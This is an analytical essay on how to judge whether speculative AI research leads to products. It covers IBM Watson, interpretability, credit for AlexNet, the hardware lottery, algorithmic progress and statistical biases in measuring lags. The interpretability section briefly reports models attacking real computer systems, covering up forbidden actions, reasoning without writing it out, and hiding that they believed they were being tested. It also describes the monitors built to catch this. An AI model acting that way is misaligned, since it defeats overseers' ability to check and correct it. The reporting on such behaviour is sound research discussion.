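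The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tried to build its own adviser with Watson. A University of Texas audit found that the centre had spent $62 million on the project by 2016. The centre shelved it without using the system to treat patients. The auditors examined contracts and payments and gave no opinion on the technology, so their findings are better evidence of poor management than of flaws in the software.

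Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, reached hospitals. At Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues compared its advice with their own specialists' for 638 breast cancer patients and found agreement in 93% of cases. This agreement is little evidence that patients benefited, because advice that matched the specialists' didn't change treatment, and the study couldn't show which advice was right in the other cases.

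In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the developers had trained the system on a small number of invented patients instead of real patient records. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to an investment firm.

The quiz was evidence that Watson could find facts. But a quiz question has one answer, usually already written down, whereas two good oncologists may disagree about the same patient. Watson had not yet demonstrated anything in medicine in 2011, so a careful compiler wouldn't measure the time to a medical product from that year, and the two-year lag that made IBM look so fast would disappear.

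### Interpretability and the turn to shorter-term work

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into an answer, is a current line of AI research that has not become a product. A network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't understand just by reading them. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued in *Zoom In* that researchers could identify meaningful features inside a network and trace the "circuits" connecting them. Olah later helped found Anthropic, where this became a major research programme.

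Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the interpretability team's main aim was to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, Lindsey says, the team moved substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months, though it still does some basic science.

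This is partly because the need has become more urgent. Developers have often checked a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so this check may be getting weaker. Anthropic also wants to know why its models have sometimes attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Meanwhile, fully explaining models has proved difficult.

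Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move in 2025 from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems the team could solve directly and measure. Earlier that year, the team had found that a much simpler statistical method detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular tool for splitting activations into separate features.

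The more useful tool so far translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model under study together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

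This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and the second copy could in principle learn to decode misleading text, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

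Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools of this kind, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The research still has not achieved its much larger original aim, but it has produced a useful by-product, as Cyc did for its customers.

Whether the monitors make interpretability a successful research line depends on how a compiler defines success and the line itself. Nobody outside Anthropic buys the monitors, so they would fail a test that required ten paying organisations, but they would pass one that required only that people depend on the technique. It is also unclear whether they belong to the same research line. The original programme tried to break networks into parts, while the new tool describes an activation as a whole without identifying the mechanism that produced it. However, the tool uses the older idea of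 testing a description by reconstructing the activation from it, and many of the same people worked on both. A compiler would record a success if they defined the line as "understanding what happens inside networks", but probably not if they defined it as "breaking networks into parts".

It is too early to call the first aim a failure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying neurons directly because they misread the early evidence. Many neurons in older image networks seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this to ordinary design flaws, and finds that in an image network without them, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if researchers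 knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have the harder job of explaining how billions of neurons produce a decision together.

At least one research goal has a deadline. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is less demanding than full understanding, but present monitors don't yet do it.

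## Which research deserves credit for a product

Even when a research line clearly led to a product, other research usually contributed too. A record that gives one line all the credit makes that line look like a better investment than it was. The National Academies list uses of computer vision, from automated parking to screening mammograms, and conclude that almost all of this success is "rooted in government-funded research". That could mean the funded work came first, or that the products would not exist without it. A historian can establish the first claim by checking dates, which is enough to trace a product's origins, but the second depends on what would have happened without the funded work.

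Many histories of the computer include Charles Babbage as a forerunner because he designed a programmable machine in 1837. But modern computing did not develop continuously from his ideas, as Hooker (2020) points out in *The Hardware Lottery*. Engineers rediscovered the stored program and other parts of his design about a century later, when they had the components to make them work. Computers would probably have arrived at much the same time without him.

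### Three tests for an ancestor

The first test is whether anyone could have built the product at that time without the research. The second is whether someone else would soon have done the same work. The third, and most informative, is how much later the product would have arrived without the research. Mansfield asked company executives a version of the third question, and they could only guess.

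Backpropagation passes the test of necessity, because practically every modern neural network depends on it. It is the standard way to train a network with several layers, and works backwards from the final error to calculate how much to adjust each connection. But Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and its reinvention to 1976 and again to 1988. If the inventors of 1963 had done something else, the method would have appeared in 1976, and products would probably have arrived no later, since hardly anyone trained useful networks with it before the late 1980s. So a method can be indispensable even though each of its inventors made little difference. This matters to a funder, because a grant pays particular people to do the work sooner.

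### What AlexNet needed

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that changed computer vision in 2012, is a good case for these tests because its main ingredients came from different fields. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at each picture. AlexNet got 16.4% of the pictures wrong, or 15.3% in a version trained on extra pictures. Every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had got at least 25% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

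In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) describes three ingredients of AlexNet. The first was the neural network, trained by backpropagation. The second was ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li began in 2006 against conventional wisdom. Her group collected pictures from the web, sorted them with WordNet, an existing database of English words, and paid online workers to label them. The third was the graphics chip, which manufacturers developed for games. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its chips much easier to program for other purposes. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

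A company with Google's budget could have managed without graphics chips, but a student could not. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

In 2011 DanNet, a similar network that Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland had trained on graphics chips, won four image-recognition contests. But the contests used smaller datasets, and most vision researchers carried on as before, so the ImageNet dataset seems to have been necessary at least to persuade them. It is harder to say whether someone else would have built it. The pictures, WordNet and the paid workers were available to anyone, but nobody else had combined them on that scale.

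DanNet is also some evidence that another group would soon have matched AlexNet. The best ImageNet entries had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. If they had kept improving by 2.4 percentage points a year, they would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% around 2015, so AlexNet was about three years early. AI Impacts, which looks for inventions more than ten years ahead of the trend, found that AlexNet wasn't one. Two contests are weak evidence of a trend, and the older methods might have stalled. But the Swiss group or another like it might also have entered ImageNet within a year or two, in which case the Toronto team brought the result forward by less than three years.

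This estimate covers only the team's last step. DanNet would not have existed if others hadn't spent decades working on neural networks, and nobody knows how long the field would have taken without that work.

### Sharing the credit

If every necessary ingredient gets full credit, AlexNet counts as three successes. One way to avoid this is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. You consider every order in which the ingredients could be added, and credit each ingredient with the average amount it adds across those orders. Three necessary ingredients can be added in six orders. Nothing works until the last one is added, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

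Suppose instead that ordinary processors could have delivered 40% of the benefit. The graphics chips then contribute the remaining 60%, and only when they are added last, so their share falls to 20%. The network and the dataset get 40% each.

Sharing credit among research lines can change a track record. Suppose there are 100 research lines and ten products, and each product needed three lines that no other product used. Then 30% of the lines contributed to a product, but the average line gets credit for only 0.1 products. The 30% figure measures how often research gets used. An investor comparing product revenue with research costs should use the 0.1 figure, because the 30% figure would count each product's revenue three times.

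On this accounting, neural-network research loses more than half of the credit for its most famous success, and graphics research gains part of the credit for a success that nobody had forecast. Someone assessing computer graphics in 1995 would have listed games, films and engineering design as its uses. Hooker calls the use of graphics chips for neural networks "entirely unimagined", though Nvidia had at least prepared for customers from other fields. A forward cohort that followed graphics research only towards its stated aims would miss this contribution. The success also depended on things that a funder of AI couldn't have bought in 1995 with a grant to a neural-network laboratory, such as the games industry and a web full of photographs.

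### Sutton and Hooker on why ideas win

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that can use more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He thinks researchers choose badly because they work as if the available computing were fixed. It nearly is during a single project, so adding expert knowledge gives better results. Over a longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that simpler methods do better, and the expert knowledge often makes a system harder to scale.

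His examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search and learning succeeded about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which needed much more computation. Neural networks, which use even less human knowledge and more computation, later did better still.

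Hooker says that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications, preferably all at once. Ordinary processors worked through instructions in sequence and lost time moving numbers to and from memory. AI researchers' favourite languages, LISP and Prolog, were also unhelpful because they were designed for logic. Even the special parallel computers of the time, such as the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, mostly suited logic programs.

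Both accounts explain why neural networks had to wait, but they lead to different advice about an idea that is failing.

| Failing idea | Advice that follows from Sutton | Advice that follows from Hooker |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in 1990 | Wait, because they improve with more computing | Build or find parallel chips |
| Cyc's hand-entered knowledge | Stop, because cheaper computing will favour its rivals | Stop, because it already had suitable languages and machines |
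| Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects from new angles | Be sceptical, because they build in an idea of how parts form objects | Test them on hardware that suits them |

Sutton weakens his argument by choosing cases where the general method won and leaving out general methods that failed despite plenty of computing. The Fifth Generation project is arguably one such failure, since its planners relied on fast parallel search through logical rules. Sutton could answer that people still had to write the rules.

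Hooker's argument can be misused in a different way, because advocates of almost any failed idea can blame the hardware. Expert systems had both a language and hardware made for them, in the form of LISP machines, and still lost their market, so suitable hardware isn't enough. Hooker argues that a breakthrough needs several things to go right at once, and concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

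Someone who blames the hardware should at least propose a test. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that AI developers use. A researcher could compare small capsule networks with small conventional ones on accuracy alone. If the capsule networks were less accurate, a faster chip probably wouldn't make them competitive. If they were more accurate, someone would still have to pay to develop the chip, which in 2020 typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years.

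The same problem may affect ideas that are new today. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which adapts the method behind image generators to writing. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, because researchers can influence chip design by writing software for new hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a market. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that popular methods also improve because more people work on finding the best settings for them. A new idea with ten researchers working on it will therefore look worse against transformers than it deserves to, though nobody can say by how much.

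### Dividing up the progress of language models

Several groups have tried to measure how much of AI's recent progress came from new algorithms, more computing and better data. They usually compare how much computing older and newer methods need to reach the same score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used Shapley values to divide credit for progress on ImageNet and found that algorithms had mattered about as much as computing.

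Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), developers could match an earlier result with half the computing after about 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. That pace seems to suggest a steady supply of new ideas.

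In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those ideas by removing improvements from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

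They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network that reads one word at a time, grew with the amount of computing. They extended this trend to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, well below what the largest used, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The larger is the switch to transformers, and the other is a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from.

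If this is right, much of what looked like a stream of inventions was developers using bigger computers to get more out of one 2017 idea. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. For a series of ever larger models of one modern design, the estimated efficiency gain is 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but zero when measured against a standard transformer.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, Ho accepts that data and scale probably explain a lot of what Ho's earlier work measured. But Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. Ho's best guess is that the computing needed for a given ability now falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The published estimates, with error bars, range from 1.1-fold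 to 300-fold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to computing. Computing for the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry made computing only 7.5 times as effective. Algorithms mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold.

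The data from Mertens and colleagues begin when nearly all leading language models were already transformers, so their analysis can't credit the transformer as a new algorithm. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the extra computing would have achieved much less without the transformer. In that case, some of the credit that Mertens and colleagues give to computing belongs to research from before 2022.

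Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better model design. They trained small models using combinations of public datasets and designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had reached a similar view from experience in the field. Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered, because its main contribution may have been to stop very large training runs from breaking down. Their small models couldn't show that benefit, and other studies would attribute it to increased computing.

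It is also easy to count the same gain twice. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company that buys more chips. Connecting them cuts the share of capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers restore the share to 60% and call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. Anyone who multiplies that improvement by the growth in chips has counted the same gain twice.

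Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training such models, also tries to explain why matching OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 now costs $73 instead of about $43,000. This 600-fold fall could be split into factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and eight from better data. These numbers are guesses, but they show that a record of progress in "algorithms" could easily include most of the gain or leave it out, depending on what the word covers.

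These disagreements affect forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms to get growth of about tenfold a year. If computing stopped growing, someone using this method would still expect algorithms to improve at the same rate, while Gundlach and colleagues would expect much of that improvement to stop too. Computing also helps people discover algorithms. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

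*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers support to laboratories such as Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models with less data and computing. It suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they expected more computing, and that they might find better small-scale methods if computing were limited. Such ideas are hard for a funder to test cheaply. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about sixfold to 26-fold with 30 times as much computing, so a small trial would have badly underrated it.

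### Ancestors of successes and failures

People often trace the research behind a successful product but rarely the research behind a failure. AI researchers had largely rejected neural networks by the early 1970s. Hsu describes how cognitive scientists in San Diego, working outside the AI community, revived them in the 1980s under the name "connectionism". Someone listing AI research in 1985 might reasonably have left them out. Neural networks are now central to the field's history, so AI gets credit for work that many of its own researchers had dismissed.

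Histories of AI, by contrast, tend to leave out the earlier research that led to failures. Geoffrey Hinton helped develop both AlexNet and capsule networks, but histories of his earlier work on backpropagation usually mention AlexNet, and few mention that it led to capsule networks too. If earlier research gets credit for a success, its record should also include the failures it led to.

People who compile these records can limit hindsight bias by using evidence from before the product succeeded, such as a paper's references or the code it reused, to choose which earlier research to credit. The next step is to list everything else that came from that research. An early idea that led to one famous product and 40 forgotten projects is much weaker evidence for funding similar ideas than the famous product alone would suggest.

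### What failed programmes pass on

Defenders of speculative research can fairly reply that strict accounting, which follows only the products of each project, leaves out people, tools and training. It is well documented that neural network researchers passed on skills during years when other methods often outperformed theirs. Hinton worked with the San Diego group before moving to Toronto, where LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher and Sutskever, who went on to co-found OpenAI, was later a student.

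The compiler could record such transfers separately, naming the person or tool that moved and the later work that depended on it. The compiler should still apply the test of substitution to them, because a talented student would probably have trained somewhere else if the programme had never existed. Training people is a good reason to fund research in general, but nearly every research programme does it, so it is a poor reason to choose one speculative idea over another.

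Tools can be a better reason, because some projects produce much more reusable ones than others. Before starting on ImageNet, Krizhevsky had already written software for training convolutional networks on graphics chips and tested it on a much smaller set of pictures. Other researchers could have used that software even if AlexNet had lost the contest.

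## Missing failures, unfinished cases and whether delays are shrinking

A list of successes can make the delay between research and product appear to be shrinking when it isn't, because slow projects that began recently haven't had time to get onto the list. So such a list can't by itself confirm the common belief that research now reaches customers sooner than it used to, even in AI, which looks like the clearest case.

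### How steady delays can seem to shrink

Suppose researchers start 300 lines of work every year, and 10% of them eventually become products. The successful lines take anywhere from 1 to 30 years, spread evenly, so each year's group yields one product a year for 30 years. The success rate and the range of delays stay the same from year to year. A historian now looks at the groups that began 30, 20 and 10 years ago.

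| Group began | Products so far | Share of the 300 lines | Mean lag of those products | Chance that a line without a product will still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years ago | 30 | 10% | 15.5 years | 0% |
| 20 years ago | 20 | 6.7% | 10.5 years | 3.6% |
| 10 years ago | 10 | 3.3% | 5.5 years | 6.9% |

The youngest group contains just as many slow successes as the oldest, but the historian can't see them yet, so the mean lag seems to have fallen by ten years in two decades. This is called right truncation, and it affects any sample that holds only finished cases. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same problem in an epidemic. If analysts count only patients whose stay has ended, the sample includes last week's admissions only if those patients left within days, so hospital stays look shorter than they are.

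Counting the youngest group's 290 unfinished lines as failures is also a mistake, because 20 of them will succeed. It makes the success rate seem to have fallen from 10% to 3.3%. The outcomes of these unfinished lines are censored, meaning they are not yet known. Someone who made both mistakes would wrongly conclude that research now succeeds less often but more quickly, and could probably find a plausible explanation for it.

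Survivorship bias affects even the oldest group. Someone who hears only about its 30 products will calculate the right mean lag, 15.5 years, but won't learn that 270 other lines failed. Waiting longer solves the problem of unfinished cases but tends to worsen survivorship bias, because people lose track of old failures.

People who study only successes can also honestly but wrongly conclude that a project's chances improve the longer they wait. Van den Bulte and Iyengar (2011), in *Tricked by Truncation*, showed mathematically and with simulations that leaving out unfinished cases makes an event seem more likely as the wait grows. In the youngest group, ten of the 300 lines succeeded, one each year for ten years. If we count only those ten, the yearly chance of success seems to climb from 10% in the first year (one of ten) to 50% in the ninth (one of the remaining two) and 100% in the tenth.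 Among all 300 lines, it stayed at about a third of 1%.

Starting from this year's products and looking back still makes lags look too short if the field is growing. Suppose the number of new research lines has doubled every five years for a long time. Young lines then outnumber old ones, so most of this year's products come from recent research. Their mean lag is about seven years, even though the true mean for lines begun in any given year is still 15.5. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate the time from infection to symptoms while an outbreak is spreading. According to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, they have rarely dealt correctly with censoring, truncation or the effect of growth, and the resulting errors were large enough to matter.

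### The chance that a late line still succeeds

The last column of the table comes from a short formula. Let *c* be the share of lines that ever succeed, and *F(t)* the share of those successes that arrive by year *t*. A line that has no product at year *t* will still succeed with probability

*c*(1 − *F(t)*) / (1 − *cF(t)*).

The fraction divides the share of all lines that will succeed later by the share that have no product yet, whether or not they will succeed. After ten years in the example, a third of the successes have arrived, so the top is 10% × 2/3, or 6.7%, the bottom is 100% − 3.3%, or 96.7%, and the result is 6.9%. Counting lines gives the same answer, since 20 of the remaining 290 will succeed. After 20 years, ten of the remaining 280 will succeed, or 3.6%.

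So a line of research that starts with a 10% chance of becoming a product has lost almost two thirds of that chance after 20 years without one. But if every success took between 1 and 12 years, a line with no product after 10 years would have only a 1.8% chance. The medical cohort of 101 promises was closer to this second case, since a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years seldom got one.

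The formula gives a line that researchers abandoned in its third year the same 6.9% as one whose results are still improving, so the figure is an average for unfinished lines as a group.

### Why young research can't show how much will succeed

To use the formula, a forecaster needs *c*. Statisticians usually estimate such a share from a survival curve, named for its use in medicine, where it shows the share of patients still alive. Here the curve would show the share of lines of research that still have no product, starting at 100% and dropping each time a line leads to one.

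Unfinished lines can still contribute to the curve. For each year after the start, the statistician takes the lines still being followed that had no product when the year began, and calculates the fraction that ended the year without one. Multiplying the fractions up to each year gives the curve. An unfinished line begun ten years ago therefore counts towards the first ten years and then drops out of the calculation, without being treated as a failure.

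In the invented example, the curve falls from 100% to 90% over 30 years and then stays flat. The remaining 90% of lines will never succeed, so *c* is 10%. But nobody can read *c* off the curve until it has flattened.

Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, use a leukaemia trial to show why the length of follow-up matters. The trial followed 261 patients for up to 7.3 years and recorded who died, relapsed or finished the initial treatment without going into remission. The share of patients with none of these events levelled off at about 33%, and the last event came after 4.6 years. That was good evidence that roughly a third of the patients would stay well for a long time. When the researchers cut off the same data at one year, the share was still falling, with no sign of where it would level off. They also cite an analysis of six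 cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than later ones.

The invented research lines have the same problem at year ten. Ten of the 300 have succeeded, one a year, and at least three different explanations fit this record perfectly.

| Share that will ever succeed | Range of lags | Chance for a line with no product after ten years |
|---|---|---|
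| 3.3% | 1 to 10 years | 0% |
| 10% | 1 to 30 years | 6.9% |
| 20% | 1 to 60 years | 17.2% |

No analysis of ten years of data can show which of these rows is right. That requires longer observation or outside evidence about how long such research takes. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) gives the general requirement that observation continue until nearly everyone who will ever have the event has had it. This is hard to apply in a new field because nobody knows the longest lag in advance.

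Older fields suggest that the delay can be very long. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) tested several assumptions about delay against long-run data on American farming. They rejected the models that economists mostly use for industrial research and economic growth, and preferred one that spreads the effects of research over 50 years. They measured effects on farm productivity, which come much later than a first sale. Still, 20 years of data cannot show an effect that takes 40 years to appear.

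People who forecast sales from early figures tend to make a related error, expecting a market that is smaller and fills up sooner than the real one. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines a standard model of how products spread, in which some buyers act on their own and others imitate them. When analysts fit the model to early data, the final market it predicts is often close to the number of people who have already bought. In realistic conditions, the estimated market could be 20% too small and the estimated strength of imitation 30% too high.

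Even a flat curve can mislead. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients in which the evidence for a lasting plateau looked good at one year, when active monitoring ended, but weak with the full 1.6 years of data. AI research lines don't succeed independently, so a curve for neural networks could also have stayed nearly flat for years and then dropped after 2012.

### Published evidence that delays have fallen

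Researchers who study patents have reported shrinking delays, but their results show how hard it is to rule out truncation. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) studied papers that other scientists mostly ignored for ten years and then cited heavily. Among those eventually cited in a patent, the average wait for the first patent citation fell by about five years between papers from 1980–82 and papers from 1992–94. It fell from 14.7 to 10.1 years in chemistry and from 12.4 to 9.1 years in engineering and computer science, though in the latter it rose partway through the period. Van Raan thought that patent applicants might be discovering such papers earlier, but advised caution because individual waits varied widely.

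A bigger reason for caution is that the patent data ended in about 2012. A paper from 1981 had 31 years to receive its first citation, while one from 1993 had only 19. If waits were spread evenly from 1 to 30 years for papers of every year, this difference alone would cut the average observed wait from 15.5 years to 10, slightly more than the fall van Raan found. Real waits aren't spread so evenly, and some of the fall may be genuine. A fairer test would count only citations within 18 years of publication for every group of papers.

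*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) found a similar trend and linked it mainly to growth in the number of patents and in how often patents cite science. If companies file twice as many patents, and each cites more papers, a given paper will probably get its first citation sooner even if nobody puts the idea to use any earlier.

The effect is especially large for AI patents. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) measured how long it took for later patents to cite AI patents. When they identified AI patents by keyword, the average was 13.7 years for patents from the 1990s, 9.8 for the 2000s and 4.3 for the 2010s. These figures alone don't show that AI is speeding up. Hötte and colleagues explain in a note that the average is lower for the latest decade because their data stop in 2019. They also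 identified AI patents in three other ways. All four methods agreed on only 1.36% of the patents, but within each decade their averages were almost the same, which suggests that the cut-off affected the results much more than anything about the technology did.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) handled this problem more carefully in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, a study of patents that cite research on human-computer interaction, the field that covers mice, touchscreens and other ways of using computers. Among papers cited by a patent, the first citation came an average of 7.5 years after publication. When they included only papers from before 2000, which had had more time to be cited, the average rose to 10.4 years.

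They then worked backwards from the patents and found the opposite trend. The typical age of the research that patents cited rose from about five years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years in 2014. This method leaves out no late citations, but their papers began in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could show a lag of at most nine years. As a young field ages, patents have more old papers to cite, and the measured lag grows. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues mention a similar rise across science as a whole, which is not a young field, from about eight years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. Perhaps patent lawyers got better at searching old papers.

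So delays in one field seem to shrink or grow depending on whether the researcher starts from the papers or the patents. The shorter lag in Mansfield's second survey of companies has a different weakness, which is that a burst of new academic research could explain it. The 15-year limit can't explain the fall, because he used the same limit in both surveys.

### Potter's study of late inventions

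In May 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined how long inventions took to appear once the necessary parts and knowledge existed. He used the AI model Claude to judge when each of a wide range of inventions could first have been made, and ended up with 166 usable cases.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a post on an economics blog, presents the results as reassuring because most useful technologies arrived quite quickly once they were possible. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light, powerful engine. Such engines existed from about 1880, which made powered flight feasible by the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Inventions that came much later than they could have include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia, reinforced concrete, canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards.

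All five of these date from the nineteenth century. Potter's list can include only things that somebody has invented, so it omits anything inventors are still overlooking. A device that became feasible in 1950 but isn't invented until 2080 is missing from the list today, while one that became feasible in 1650 and appeared in 1780 is there with its full wait of 130 years. Anything that became feasible in 1990 can have waited at most 36 years. We should therefore expect shorter waits for inventions from after 1900 than for earlier ones, even if inventors had become no quicker.

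Failures are also missing. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* points out that an invention with no market may never reach the history books. People who compile lists of inventions start from those books or from an AI model trained on them.

The feasible dates are also hard to judge. *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, another post from The Roots of Progress, gives the example of the draisine, a forerunner of the bicycle that riders pushed along with their feet. Its wooden frame and iron tyres could seemingly have been made in ancient times, but it reportedly also had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. Overlooking one part like this could put the feasible date centuries too early and make a short delay look very long.

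Claude may also have made errors in the other direction. It presumably had information about when each invention appeared, which could have pulled its estimates of the feasible date towards that date and made waits look too short. Potter published the prompt and the output for every invention, so historians could date a random sample themselves and compare their dates with Claude's.

Potter measures delay from when the last missing component becomes available, which may be decades after the research began. Even if his dates are accurate, this measure is narrower than what most funders want to know. It would give much shorter delays for Babbage's computer and neural networks, because the right components for both took decades to become available. Researchers with a speculative idea often don't know which component is missing, so they can't tell whether the period Potter measures has begun.

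### Reasons to think AI really is faster

AI's lags may still have fallen. The Roots of Progress lists conditions that should bring inventions sooner, including more research effort, faster communication between researchers and larger markets, and AI now has plenty of all three.

One reason delays may be shrinking is that companies can distribute software almost instantly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts that extra copies of software cost nothing to make, but argues that scaling up still typically takes 20 years or more, because businesses wait to see how others get on and dislike changing their habits. This is a good objection to forecasts about whole industries, but a much weaker one for products that individuals can try for themselves, as the first months of DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT showed.

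Faster distribution shortens only the last stage between a first idea and mass use. Innovation Growth Lab notes that smartphones and apps such as Instagram reached a billion users far sooner than older technologies did, but the economist Benjamin Jones finds that significant scientific discoveries now take longer to make. If both are true, the total time could have stayed the same or grown.

Much AI research also now takes place inside companies that sell products. Cao and colleagues found that closer ties between research and invention are associated with shorter lags. By 2018, the typical lag was more than 14 years when patents cited other people's research, but it stayed below 6.3 years when inventors cited their own papers. Most of those self-citations came from industry, with Microsoft alone accounting for over a third. Inventors who did the research themselves don't have to find it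 in a journal or be persuaded that it works.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit, since researchers presumably patent whichever of their ideas already look useful. A company may also fail to sell what it invents. Patents later cited 65% of Xerox's papers in this field, compared with between 15% and 27% for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the University of California, but it was Apple that introduced the public to the mouse.

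Having existing customers may matter even more, as it did when Google added transformers to its search engine. An established company improving its own digital product can plausibly move much faster than AI developers could in the 1980s. People building robots have less reason to expect that speed.

The recent examples are still a biased sample. The research behind the fast launches of 2022 began in 2015 or later, so none of it could have taken more than 11 years by now, and any slower successes from the same period have yet to appear. A fair comparison would count how many older lines of research were equally quick. Expert systems, Lisp machines, convolutional networks and spam filters all reached their first customers within about seven years. The time from research to first sale may therefore have changed less than people think, though the time from first sale to a million users has clearly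 fallen, at least for products that run in a web browser.

### How to tell a real fall from a false one

The simplest remedy is to give every group the same amount of time. Someone compiling the record could list all the research lines that began in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, including those that failed, and count how many in each group had a product within five years. In the invented example, five out of 300 did in every group, or 1.7%, so the false trend disappears.

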